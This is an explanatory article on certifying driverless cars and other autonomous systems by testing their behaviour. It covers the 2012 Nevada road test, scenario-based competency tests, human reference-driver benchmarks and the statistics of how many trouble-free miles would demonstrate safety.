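# Certifying autonomous systems by testing how they behave

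## What does it mean to certify a machine by how it behaves?

Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or under its rules, that people may use a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. For software in safety-critical products, that decision has usually rested on documents such as specifications, reviews, and records of how the engineers did their work. Driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, crewless ships and diagnostic programs are harder to certify this way because they act without a person checking each decision, and much of their software comes from training on data, not from instructions that one engineer wrote and another can read. Authorities and makers therefore rely more on testing. They run the system, record what it does, and infer from the record how it will behave in use, much as examiners do in a human driving test.

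### The Nevada road test of 2012

Nevada gave a driverless car a driving test in Las Vegas on 1 May 2012. It was the first time a government body had done so on open roads. The car was a Toyota Prius with Google's automated driving system. An automated driving system is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a person driving or watching. *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* reconstructs the day from the driving log and e-mails, which the journalist Harris obtained under freedom-of-information law.

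Google had mapped the area beforehand and chose the 22-kilometre route, and Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) agreed to it. Google also ruled out self-driving in snow, ice or dense fog, and its policy was for a human to take over at railway crossings without signals. It described roundabouts as particularly challenging, and the test included none. Bruce Breslow, who ran the DMV and was one of the two examiners in the back seat, accepted this. He wrote to colleagues that the department could not fail an applicant over a manoeuvre that the applicant had said its car could not yet perform.

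Breslow and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing for the state, used a form listing common traffic situations. For each one, they marked whether it had come up and whether the car drove itself throughout, needed some help from Chris Urmson, the Google engineer in the driver's seat, or handed control to him entirely. The Prius did well in ordinary traffic. It handled four-way stops, stopped for pedestrians and merged smoothly onto a freeway, and when a bicycle weaved in front of it, it dropped back before passing safely. Breslow called it "extra cautious" at crosswalks and "perhaps overly cautious" when approaching some lights.

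Google's engineers had to take control twice. At a road partly closed for construction, the car switched back and forth between autonomous and manual modes and then braked to a halt, and Urmson took over. Wojcik also noted that the car needed help with some turns but did not describe the circumstances.

After a further drive in Carson City, the state capital, the DMV granted the first American licence to test driverless cars on public roads. Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) limited such a licence to one year and to locations that the department had approved. It normally required two trained people in the car, one of them seated where they could take complete control. The licensee also had to post a bond or cash deposit of at least $1 million. Although the licence allowed only testing, officials said the demonstrations showed the car to be as safe as a human, or perhaps safer,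 according to KQED's *Nevada Approves License For Google to Test Self-Driving Cars on Public Streets*.

### Design, process and performance

Besides the drives, the Nevada DMV's review committee considered Google's safety plans, employee training, system functions and accident reporting, according to Insurance Journal's *Nevada Issues First Autonomous Vehicle Test License to Google* (2012). The regulation also required proof that the applicant's cars had already driven 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, in varied weather, on various types of road, by day and by night. This evidence gives three grounds for certification: the system's design, the process that produced it, and its observed performance.

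Inspecting the design means examining the system's parts and how each could fail. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement ("brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance") to the lines of code that carry it out. Auditing the process means checking whether the makers wrote down requirements, reviewed one another's changes, trained their staff and followed up faults. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) classes most current certification standards as process-based. The alternative it describes is "property-based" certification, in which the applicant shows that the finished product has certain agreed properties, though experts have reached no clear consensus on what those should be. Process audits are appealing because an outsider can carry them out on paper, but they mostly establish that people did each step, while a good product depends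 on how well they did it.

Observation deals with the product itself, but it too has a poor record when used alone. Parnas (2005) reports in *Document Driven Testing and Inspection* that a nuclear plant's software still had 218 discrepancies after six years of careful testing. He compares the assurance of critical software to a tripod, which falls if any leg is missing. The three legs are precise documentation with systematic review, extensive testing, and qualified people working under approved processes. The US National Academies similarly concluded that the testing many certification schemes accept cannot generally provide the standard of evidence a highly dependable system needs.

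Machine learning makes certification harder. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, adjusted in training until the outputs fit the examples, and no line in it corresponds to a requirement such as "yield to pedestrians". *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies this missing link between code and requirements as a gap in the certification process for aircraft. The gap is widest in "end-to-end" systems such as AV2.0, from the British company Wayve. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes AV2.0 as one network, trained directly from data, that performs all the driving tasks. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, explain why such systems fit badly with ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard assigns requirements to components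 whose ways of failing engineers can list, and the end-to-end systems that drive best are the hardest to break down into such components.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that machine learning makes evidence from operation more important because it rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance. Testing practice seems to have moved in this direction. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 researchers and practitioners, of whom 20 worked on end-to-end systems. None of the 20 reported white-box testing, which gives the tester full access to the system's inner workings. Thirteen used black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, and ten used something in between. Three-quarters of the 20 came from research institutes, so the figures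 may not describe carmakers well.

Design inspection is still possible. Ghalan and her co-authors trained four small steering networks on two simulated roads. At each point along a road, they took a clear image and a degraded one (fog, night or low sun) from the same camera position and blended them using a parameter *s*, which ran from 0 (clear) to 1 (fully degraded). Then, without driving the car again, they used each network's trained weights to calculate limits that the steering could not exceed at any value of *s*. They compared those limits with the steering error that would carry the car out of its lane, where it had 0.668 metres to spare on either side. The method found conditions in which the networks trained only on clear weather failed.

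But these networks only steered, at a constant 20 miles per hour, and were kept small because the amount of calculation grows with the size of the network. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, finds formal verification of full driving systems much less developed than empirical benchmarking. A more practical way to keep part of the design open to inspection is to add a simple safety monitor, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues note that such a monitor might avoid machine learning altogether, in which case engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

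### Who certifies, and the terms they use

Two legal arrangements are common. Under *type approval*, an authority or an independent tester checks a vehicle design against set requirements before the maker may sell it. The approval covers every car of that type, so a maker might submit one robotaxi for braking and lane-keeping tests to get a thousand identical ones approved. Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its own product complies, and the regulator steps in later if something goes wrong. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports that the United States relies on self-certification, while Europe and China put automated vehicles through third-party tests. The rules are changing quickly. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the first global regulations for fully autonomous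 driving were adopted in June 2026.

Self-certification needs a standard to certify against. In 2016 the US road-safety regulator told Google that its software could count as the "driver" under federal law, but this left open whether and how the company could certify that the software met a standard written for vehicles with a human driver, as Fortune (2016) reported. Nevada used to examine autonomous vehicles itself, but Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states that the department does not test or certify vehicles before they go on the road for testing. Developers file a packet of documents and show $5 million of insurance or security, and the department issues a "Certificate of Compliance" once the packet meets the requirements.

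Whoever decides, the decision applies within an *operating domain*: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. The field calls this the "operational design domain", and Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* now defines it in law by roadway type, speed range and environmental conditions. Google set a boundary of this kind when it excluded snow, ice and dense fog. Breslow's e-mail about roundabouts states the usual principle, which is fair to the applicant as long as the car then stays off roundabouts.

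A *behavioural competency* is a named task the system must be able to do within the domain, such as stopping at a stop sign, yielding to a small pedestrian, or turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A *scenario test* stages a situation that calls for a competency, using chosen parameters, and checks the system's response. For example, a tester might have a car cut in 15 metres ahead of the vehicle, travelling 20 kilometres per hour slower, and check whether the vehicle brakes in time. The encounter with the bicycle in Las Vegas was not a scenario test because nobody had arranged it.

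*Operational testing* means running the system under the conditions of its real use, or a representative sample of them, and recording what happens. Nevada's requirement of 10,000 miles in varied conditions is an example. Whether a sample is representative depends on the system's *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. A city taxi meets double-parked vans far more often than a motorway lorry does, so the same thousand miles of test driving could represent the taxi's use well and the lorry's badly.

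The most important result is usually a *failure rate*, the probability of a defined bad event per mile, hour or task. For cars, the event might be a crash or a death. Zhao and colleagues model each mile as an independent trial with the same probability *p* of failure, which they call an acceptable approximation in many practical scenarios. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A driver who crashes on average once every 1,000 miles, a very poor record, would still complete a 14-mile drive, about the length of the one in Las Vegas, without a crash 98.6 per cent of the time. The Las Vegas drive could reveal an extremely bad driver, but it provided almost no evidence that the car was as safe as a human.

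A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One branch might be the claim that a car yields to pedestrians at crosswalks, supported by sensor tests at night, staged crossings and road data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that each claim should come with the assumptions under which its evidence stays valid. Those assumptions can fail after approval, which is one reason for *in-service monitoring*, the collection and reporting of safety events once a system is on the road. Nevada required a version of this even for test cars in 2012. Licensees had to report crashes and traffic citations within ten business days, and each car had to store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision.

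### From a sample of behaviour to behaviour in use

Certifying a system by how it behaves means inferring from its acceptable behavior under observation that it will also behave acceptably on the many occasions when nobody is watching. This inference is justified only if the observed behavior is a representative sample, the scoring is reliable, and the system stays the same after testing.

Nevada's sample was small, but a bigger problem was that the applicant had picked the route. The test took place in a desert city in May, so repeating that route a thousand times would have taught the examiners nothing about rain. Parnas argues that statistical testing is only as good as the operational profile behind it. He adds that software, unlike other engineered products, does not allow valid interpolation between test results. A bridge that carries one tonne and ten tonnes will carry five, but a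 program that works at two settings may fail at one between them. The steering experiment gives some preliminary evidence of this in driving, since checks made only at the captured conditions would have cleared a network whose worst case lay at an intermediate strength.

Knowledge of the design can fill some of these gaps. Parnas observes that, without an upper limit on the number of internal states a machine can have, one can always invent a machine that passes every test so far and fails the next. How many tests are enough therefore depends on what is inside the machine. From a regulatory perspective, *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) reaches the compatible conclusion that certifiers must also weigh design decisions to predict how a system will perform in situations it has not yet faced.

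Nevada's form was meant to let examiners score the car's behavior, and it partly did. Two examiners should agree on whether Urmson touched the controls, but they may disagree on whether the car was prudent or timid, and Breslow's comments lean one way at the crosswalks and the other way at the lights. A takeover also keeps an examiner from learning what the car would have done next. At the construction site, it might have waited harmlessly or pulled out into traffic. Wojcik's note about the turns doesn't give the circumstances, so we can't even tell from it whether the help was necessary.

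The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because human drivers mostly satisfy it. A person drives much the same the day after passing a driving test, but a software update can change how an entire fleet drives overnight. Zhao and his co-authors use a constant failure rate, which assumes a finalised vehicle in unchanging conditions, and they treat a thoroughly retrained component or a move to another country as a change that may alter the rate. Under Nevada's 2012 rules, a licensee who wanted to test in a new location had to satisfy the department that its cars could cope there, but the licensing provisions put no such duty on a licensee who rewrote the software, as companies testing prototypes do all the time. The two people in the car made this omission tolerable. Nevada's present certificates for cars in regular operation go by make, model and year alone, none of which changes when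 the same model gets new software.

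## Which requirements can be written as pass-or-fail tests?

A requirement can be written as a pass-or-fail test if a tester can repeat the situation, measure the response and compare it with a limit set beforehand. "Respond safely when a car cuts in" doesn't qualify because it doesn't specify how close the other car is, how much slower it is going, or what counts as safe. Nevada's examiners marked whether a situation had come up and who was driving when it did, but those marks don't show how hard the situation was or give enough detail to repeat it.

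*Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019) set out an early three-part plan for such tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles. *Accelerated evaluation* covers car-following, lane changes and left turns in traffic that the testers make riskier than real traffic. *Behaviour competence* is a list of scenarios that the car must handle. *Corner cases* are situations at the edge of the operating domain, such as a pedestrian running out when the car is at top speed and its view is blocked. The Mcity researchers compiled 50 competence scenarios and kept the 35 that matched major crash types and fitted their track. For low-speed shuttles on a fixed path, they found 16 were enough.

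Peng also wanted the exact speeds and gaps drawn at random, because developers can tune a car to pass a test whose numbers they know. To keep the tests fair, the testers would rate the cases by difficulty and give every car the same number of cases at each level.

### How a cut-in becomes a test

Liu, Yan and colleagues developed the idea into a Driver Licensing Test of 14 scenarios in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), and renamed it the Behavioral Competency Test in 2026. Their worked example is the cut-in, where the car under test drives straight ahead and a car in the next lane moves in front of it. The case starts when the other car begins to move sideways.

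The testers next choose the parameters. They treat the car as a black box and can't set its speed, so they control the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds at the start. The other car then crosses at constant speed on a fixed curve and doesn't react to the tested car. This is simpler than real traffic, where a human driver might see the danger and swerve back, but it lets a robot on a track repeat the manoeuvre. It also reduces each case to two numbers, so the testers can plot all possible cut-ins on a two-dimensional chart.

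To find out which parts of the chart matter, Liu, Wang and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. For each combination of gap and speed, they calculated the least braking that would avoid a collision and compared it with how hard human drivers had braked. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) gives the resulting limits for a car travelling at 8.3 metres per second (30 km/h).

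| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Human drivers who braked harder | Used in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 0.27 | more than 80% | no |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | 10 to 80% | yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | 1 to 10% | yes |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | under 1% | yes, most densely |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 | beyond tyre grip on a dry road | no |

The testers can't try every point on the chart, so they need a rule for spacing the cases. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. A pass counts for cases within a distance of 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk of the case tested, so passing a low-risk case covers a wider area of the chart than passing a high-risk one. The testers add cases until the calculated confidence reaches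 95 per cent.

This is interpolation between test results, which Parnas warned is not valid for software. The cut-in example goes further by setting the probability of no hidden failure around a passed case to 1. The 95 per cent figure therefore depends on that assumption, and a car with an odd fault between two test points could still reach it.

In the last step, the testers run each case three times, since neither the car nor the equipment behaves identically every time. One collision in any run fails the case, and therefore the competency and the whole test. The rule is strict, but three runs are too few to reliably catch occasional crashes. A car that crashed in one out of ten attempts at a case would still get through all three runs 73 per cent of the time.

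### What the tests found in Autoware

Liu and his colleagues applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulation of the Mcity track. In 2025 they wrote that the 14 scenarios represent 71.5 per cent of urban crash types, and in 2026 that the scenarios represent 63.3 per cent of all crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. Both figures count a type of crash, such as a rear-end collision, as covered if a scenario can produce it, even if the test doesn't recreate the circumstances of the real crashes.

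The 2025 paper's full results list six passes and eight failures out of 14. Its abstract agrees, but its introduction incorrectly gives eight passes. The 2026 paper also reports six passes, but they are a different six.

| Competency | 2025: cases failed | 2026: runs ending in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 14 of 46 | 0% (pass) |
| Follow the car ahead | 0 of 40 (pass) | 0% (pass) |
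| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0% (pass) |
| Respond to an oncoming car drifting over | 51 of 51 | 71.2% |
| Go straight while another car turns left in front | 21 of 57 | 55.6% |
| Turn left while another car goes straight | 0 of 53 (pass) | 2.6% |
| Go straight while another car turns right in front | 39 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Turn right while another car goes straight | 11 of 37 | 32.4% |
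| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 26 of 33 | 78.8% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0 of 50 (pass) | 0% (pass) |
| Merge into a roundabout | 0 of 40 (pass) | 6.7% |
| Respond to a car merging into a roundabout | 55 of 74 | 45.9% |
| Respond to a stopped car partly blocking the lane | 0 of 84 (pass) | 0% (pass) |
| Respond to a traffic light | 0 of 40 (pass) | 0% (pass) |

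Four of Autoware's verdicts changed, from fail to pass on cut-ins and same-direction drifting, and from pass to fail on left turns and merging into a roundabout. The choice of cases may explain part of this, since the left-turn set grew from 53 to 91 and the cut-in set shrank from 46 to 36, but the roundabout set stayed at 40. A verdict that depends on a single collision can easily change when testers alter the cases or the set-up, so a certificate would need to specify the versions of both the test and the software.

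Some of the failures were clear. In one 2025 case, rated as low risk in the study, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead of the vehicle. Autoware braked only when the vehicle was very close to the pedestrian, never harder than 2.5 m/s², and hit them.

Autoware avoided a collision in all 108 cut-in runs of 2026, and in 98 of them it began braking at the very start of the case, faster than any human reacts. The testers had bypassed Autoware's perception software and supplied the exact positions of the other road users, which probably explains much of the speed. The result therefore applies to the system's decisions, and a car that had to detect the vehicle cutting in with its own cameras might do worse.

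Autoware also passed the test in which a car drifts over from the next lane, but in 31 of those 108 runs its front went past the rear of the intruding car, leaving the two side by side. It did not steer away from the oncoming car in any of 153 runs. Forty-four of those runs ended without a collision, but in 20 the cars happened to miss each other, and in the other 24 the test stopped while they were still at least 9.8 metres apart.

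Because a collision count misses all this, the 2026 version also grades each run on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. One measure is *time headway*, the gap to the car ahead divided by one's own speed. Between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds counts as normal, and German traffic law treats less than 0.9 seconds as endangering others. Autoware passed car-following with headways of 5.5 to 9.4 seconds, which would encourage other drivers to cut in. Many of the scale's boundaries come from laws and studies of human driving, but others are "engineering calibrations" made for the paper. The grades don't affect the verdict, so a car graded ultra-conservative can still pass.

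### The track test and the call for a national test

The same group tested two of the competencies on a real Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. A dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and a dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk. Both rode on low robotic platforms that can survive being run over. The testers had no access to the Tesla's software and timed the manoeuvres with a satellite positioning receiver attached to the car.

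The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each competency. Autoware had failed both competencies in simulation, but it was tested on 99 cases for one and 33 for the other, so the two systems can't be compared fairly from these results. The results do show that outsiders can run this kind of test on a commercial car without the maker's help.

Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan test centre, wants the government to require self-driving vehicles to pass a national driver's test before using public roads (Fortune, 2024). The test would set minimum standards for the traffic situations in which each manufacturer wants its vehicles to operate. In February 2026, Liu asked a congressional subcommittee to fund research towards a national safety framework (Mcity, 2026).

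US regulators already run pass-or-fail tests of driver-assistance features. The Miami Herald reported in May 2026 that the Tesla Model Y was the first vehicle to pass a new set of these tests, which covers automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, and blind-spot warning and intervention. These features assist a human driver, whereas Liu's proposal concerns vehicles that have to do all the driving themselves.

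### Pass marks from a reference driver

The Michigan test fails a car for any collision it could physically have avoided. Regulators have usually wanted a limit closer to what people can do. They can set one with a *reference driver model*, which is a formula or simulation of how an attentive human would respond. A collision then counts as *preventable* if the modelled driver would avoid it, and the machine must avoid it too.

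UN Regulation 157 contains the best-known examples. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions. The text from the UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the vehicle rules, requires the system to avoid a collision with a car cutting in if

time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

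where *v* is the closing speed and the time to collision is the gap divided by *v*. The formula describes a machine that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the two cars are moving at the same speed. It applies only if the other car is slower and holds its speed.

An annex to the regulation describes a model of a "competent and careful" human driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) lists the model's values. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² (0.774 g). The modelled driver can't steer to avoid a crash, and brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds.

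At a closing speed of 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second, the two pass marks are far apart. The formula gives a limit of 5.56/12 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 4.5 metres. The modelled driver needs 10 metres, covering 6.4 metres before braking at all, 2.9 metres while the brakes build up, and 0.7 metres at full braking.

The two gaps are measured at different moments, though. In the driver model, timing starts when the other car has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The formula uses the gap later, when that car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and it applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In 0.72 seconds the gap closes by 4 metres, so a gap of 4.5 metres at the marking was 8.5 metres when the movement became visible.

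Even with this correction, the formula and the modelled driver can disagree about which crashes a maker must prevent, and neither is always stricter. Suppose that a car cuts in quickly, with the minimum 0.72 seconds of visible movement, and is 5 metres ahead at the marking. The formula requires the system to avoid it. But the gap was only 9 metres when the movement began, and a modelled driver who started reacting then would hit the other car. Now suppose that the other car drifts in slowly, taking 1.5 seconds to go from 0.375 metres off-centre to the formula's reference point, and is then 3 metres ahead. The formula doesn't require the system to avoid it, but the modelled driver, who had over 11 metres in which to respond, stops in time.

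Olleja and his co-authors tested how well the modelled driver represents a competent and careful person. They took 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers in ordinary driving. In each, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the record and let the model respond instead. The model generally braked later than the volunteers had, and it crashed in three cases.

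A second model from the annex was tested on the same cases. It judges danger by degree instead of by fixed thresholds, and brakes in proportion to the threat. It generally braked much earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. The paper concludes that this model is too careful and the first is not careful enough.

The three crashes call for some caution because the researchers used only near-crashes, which guaranteed that none of the human drivers had crashed. In a random sample of cut-ins, some of them would have. The sample also leaves out distracted drivers and those who steered. The late braking is harder to explain by how the sample was chosen, because the official driver braked later than attentive people facing the same threat. A machine could match this official driver and still hit a car that an ordinary volunteer had avoided.

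Waymo, the robotaxi company, built its own benchmark, NIEON, which represents a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. No real driver meets that standard all the time. The modelled driver's response time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user is doing something unexpected, not on a fixed distance from the lane centre.

In 2022 Waymo's engineers reported a trial on a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes. In simulation, they replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with the model of a constantly attentive driver and then with Waymo's system. The model prevented 62.5 per cent of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent, so constant attention would have saved many of these people, but not all. Waymo's system prevented 75 per cent and cut the risk by 93 per cent. The trial is weaker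 evidence about Waymo's system, because the company built both the benchmark and the product, and because the set is so small that the difference in crashes prevented is only a couple of cases.

Regulators have not settled on one model of the competent and careful driver. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which covers automated driving systems generally, uses this driver as a general comparator and does not presume that any one approach is better. Makers would explain how they apply the comparator, which would give them considerable influence over their own pass mark.

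### A safe distance without a human model

A pass mark can also come from physics and explicit assumptions about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed such a scheme in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe distance *d* behind another car:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

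Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car ahead. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes at *B*, the hardest braking anyone needs to expect. The car behind keeps accelerating at *a* for its whole response time *ρ*, then brakes no harder than *b*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

A car travelling at 60 km/h behind one at 40 km/h again has a closing speed of 20 km/h. With a response time of 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the RSS safe distance is 53.5 metres. If the car behind can guarantee braking of 6 m/s², the distance falls to 39 metres. Both are many times the 4.5 metres in the UN formula, mainly because RSS allows for the car ahead braking hard at any moment, while the UN formula assumes that it holds its speed. RSS gives the distance to keep in normal driving, while the UN formula gives the distance below which a crash in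 an emergency is excusable.

The scheme's central claim is that road users will not collide if they all keep these distances and respond as the rules prescribe. This assumes that others stay within the chosen limits. A car that hits a concrete block and stops decelerates faster than any plausible *B*, and on ice the car behind may not achieve *b*. The formula also doesn't supply the values, so a regulator who adopts it still has to decide how much risk to accept. Cautious values produce gaps long enough that other drivers will fill them, but less cautious values sometimes make the gaps too short.

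RSS also assigns responsibility, which is useful for settling blame after a crash. If a driver cuts in too closely and collides with a car that responded properly, only the driver is at fault. But a certifier also needs to know how often a system ends up in crashes for which others are to blame.

### What these methods measure well and badly

These methods measure some qualities well. From the easiest to the hardest, they are:

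- **Collisions.** Two testers will almost never disagree about whether the cars touched.
- **Gaps and speeds.** Regulation 157 sets minimum following distances that anyone with a positioning receiver can check. At 60 km/h, for example, a car must stay 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the one ahead.
- **Reaction and braking.** The Michigan researchers call a reaction fast if it takes under 0.7 seconds and slow if it takes over 1.5, after studies of human drivers. The main difficulty is deciding when the hazard began, as the two UN pass marks show.
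- **Obedience to signals.** Autoware made the correct choice in all 40 traffic-light cases. But a light is an unusually clear rule, and the authors say that testers would need many more scenarios to cover local traffic law.

They measure other qualities badly, with the worst last:

- **Courtesy.** Testers can measure parts of it. Under Regulation 157, a car changing lanes must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s². The rest is vaguer. Peng wanted cars to show "roadmanship", driving that is neither too aggressive nor too timid, but put it off until someone could define it better. The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) had to decide whether lane-keeping systems treat others "with reasonable consideration". It relied on rules about following distance and detecting vehicles alongside, with evidence from documents, sensor checks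 and a demonstration drive, "insofar as situations may arise". A car could satisfy all of these and never let anyone merge.
- **Anticipation.** Regulation 157 requires "anticipatory behaviour" but gives no number for it. A staged test is poorly suited to finding one, because it begins when the hazard does. A good driver avoids lingering in another car's blind spot and so meets fewer cut-ins, but a tester who stages the cut-in anyway gives no credit for this. Liu and his colleagues leave that skill to a separate simulation of whole trips, the Driving Intelligence Test.
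- **When to bend a rule.** Regulation 157 lets a car cross a lane marking to get round an obstacle if this "can be considered not to increase the risk", and the maker has to persuade the examiners that its system judges this well. Priority raises the same problem. When another car pushed into the roundabout, Autoware had the right of way and still crashed in 45.9 per cent of runs. A collision test would have it give way, but a car that gave way to everyone might never get round, and none of these pass marks fixes how pushy the other driver must be before yielding is the better choice.

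## How much trouble-free operation would show that a system is safe?

A car that passes every staged cut-in may still crash too often in service, because a staged test doesn't measure how often each danger comes up or how often the car mishandles it. Testers can measure both through operational testing. Serious failures are rare, so most of the miles they record are trouble-free. They can use simple probability to calculate how many such miles they need.

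### The 3/p rule

If each mile is again an independent trial with failure probability *p*, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An authority that wants to rule out failure rates of *p* or worse can choose *n* so that a car with rate *p* would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car crashes no more than once in 1,000 miles, testers therefore need about 3,000 miles without a crash.

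Deaths are much rarer. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 0.0000000109 and 3/*p* is about 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A death during the test increases the number of miles required. If a car with failure rate *p* drives *n* miles, the expected number of deaths is *m* = *np*, and the chance of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when *m* is 4.74, which corresponds to 435 million miles at the human rate. If there are two deaths, the test requires 578 million miles.

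Testers must decide beforehand how many deaths to allow. If they plan on 275 million miles and extend the test to 435 million only when somebody dies, they give a dangerous car a second chance to pass. A car with exactly the same death rate as human drivers would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

### What 95 per cent confidence means

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a car worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that a car that passed is safe.

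Suppose companies submit 100 designs, of which ten are a hundred times safer than human drivers and 90 are very slightly worse. Each design drives 275 million miles. Nearly all of the ten safe designs finish without a death, and so do four or five of the 90 worse ones, by luck. About a third of the designs that pass are therefore worse than a human driver, although each passed a test with 95 per cent confidence. The probability that a design that passes is safe depends on how many of the submitted designs were safe, which the 3/*p* rule does not take into account.

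A test that requires 275 million miles without a death would also fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and a car ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. A death during testing is therefore weak evidence that a car is less safe than human drivers.

### The impossibility results of 1993

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone tried to license a driverless car. Critical computers in airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion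 hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

Engineers had hoped to save time with *reliability growth models*, which forecast a program's failure rate from its record as engineers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program from an earlier experiment. Its chance of failing on any one input had dropped from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

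They found an exception. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. But a flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs every second, and testers can't reduce that rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They defended the one-in-a-billion requirement as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they found no way to show that complex software met the requirement.

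Debugging yields less and less because engineers find and remove the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the program. To be confident in the repaired version, engineers have to run it for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

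Other researchers often cited the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Faster computers had since made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and detects wrong answers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

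Cars are a little easier to test than airliners in this respect. At 25 miles per hour, human-driven cars have about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, just short of what Butler and Finelli called ultrareliable (less than one failure in 10 million hours). A car a hundred times safer would easily meet that standard.

### What RAND added

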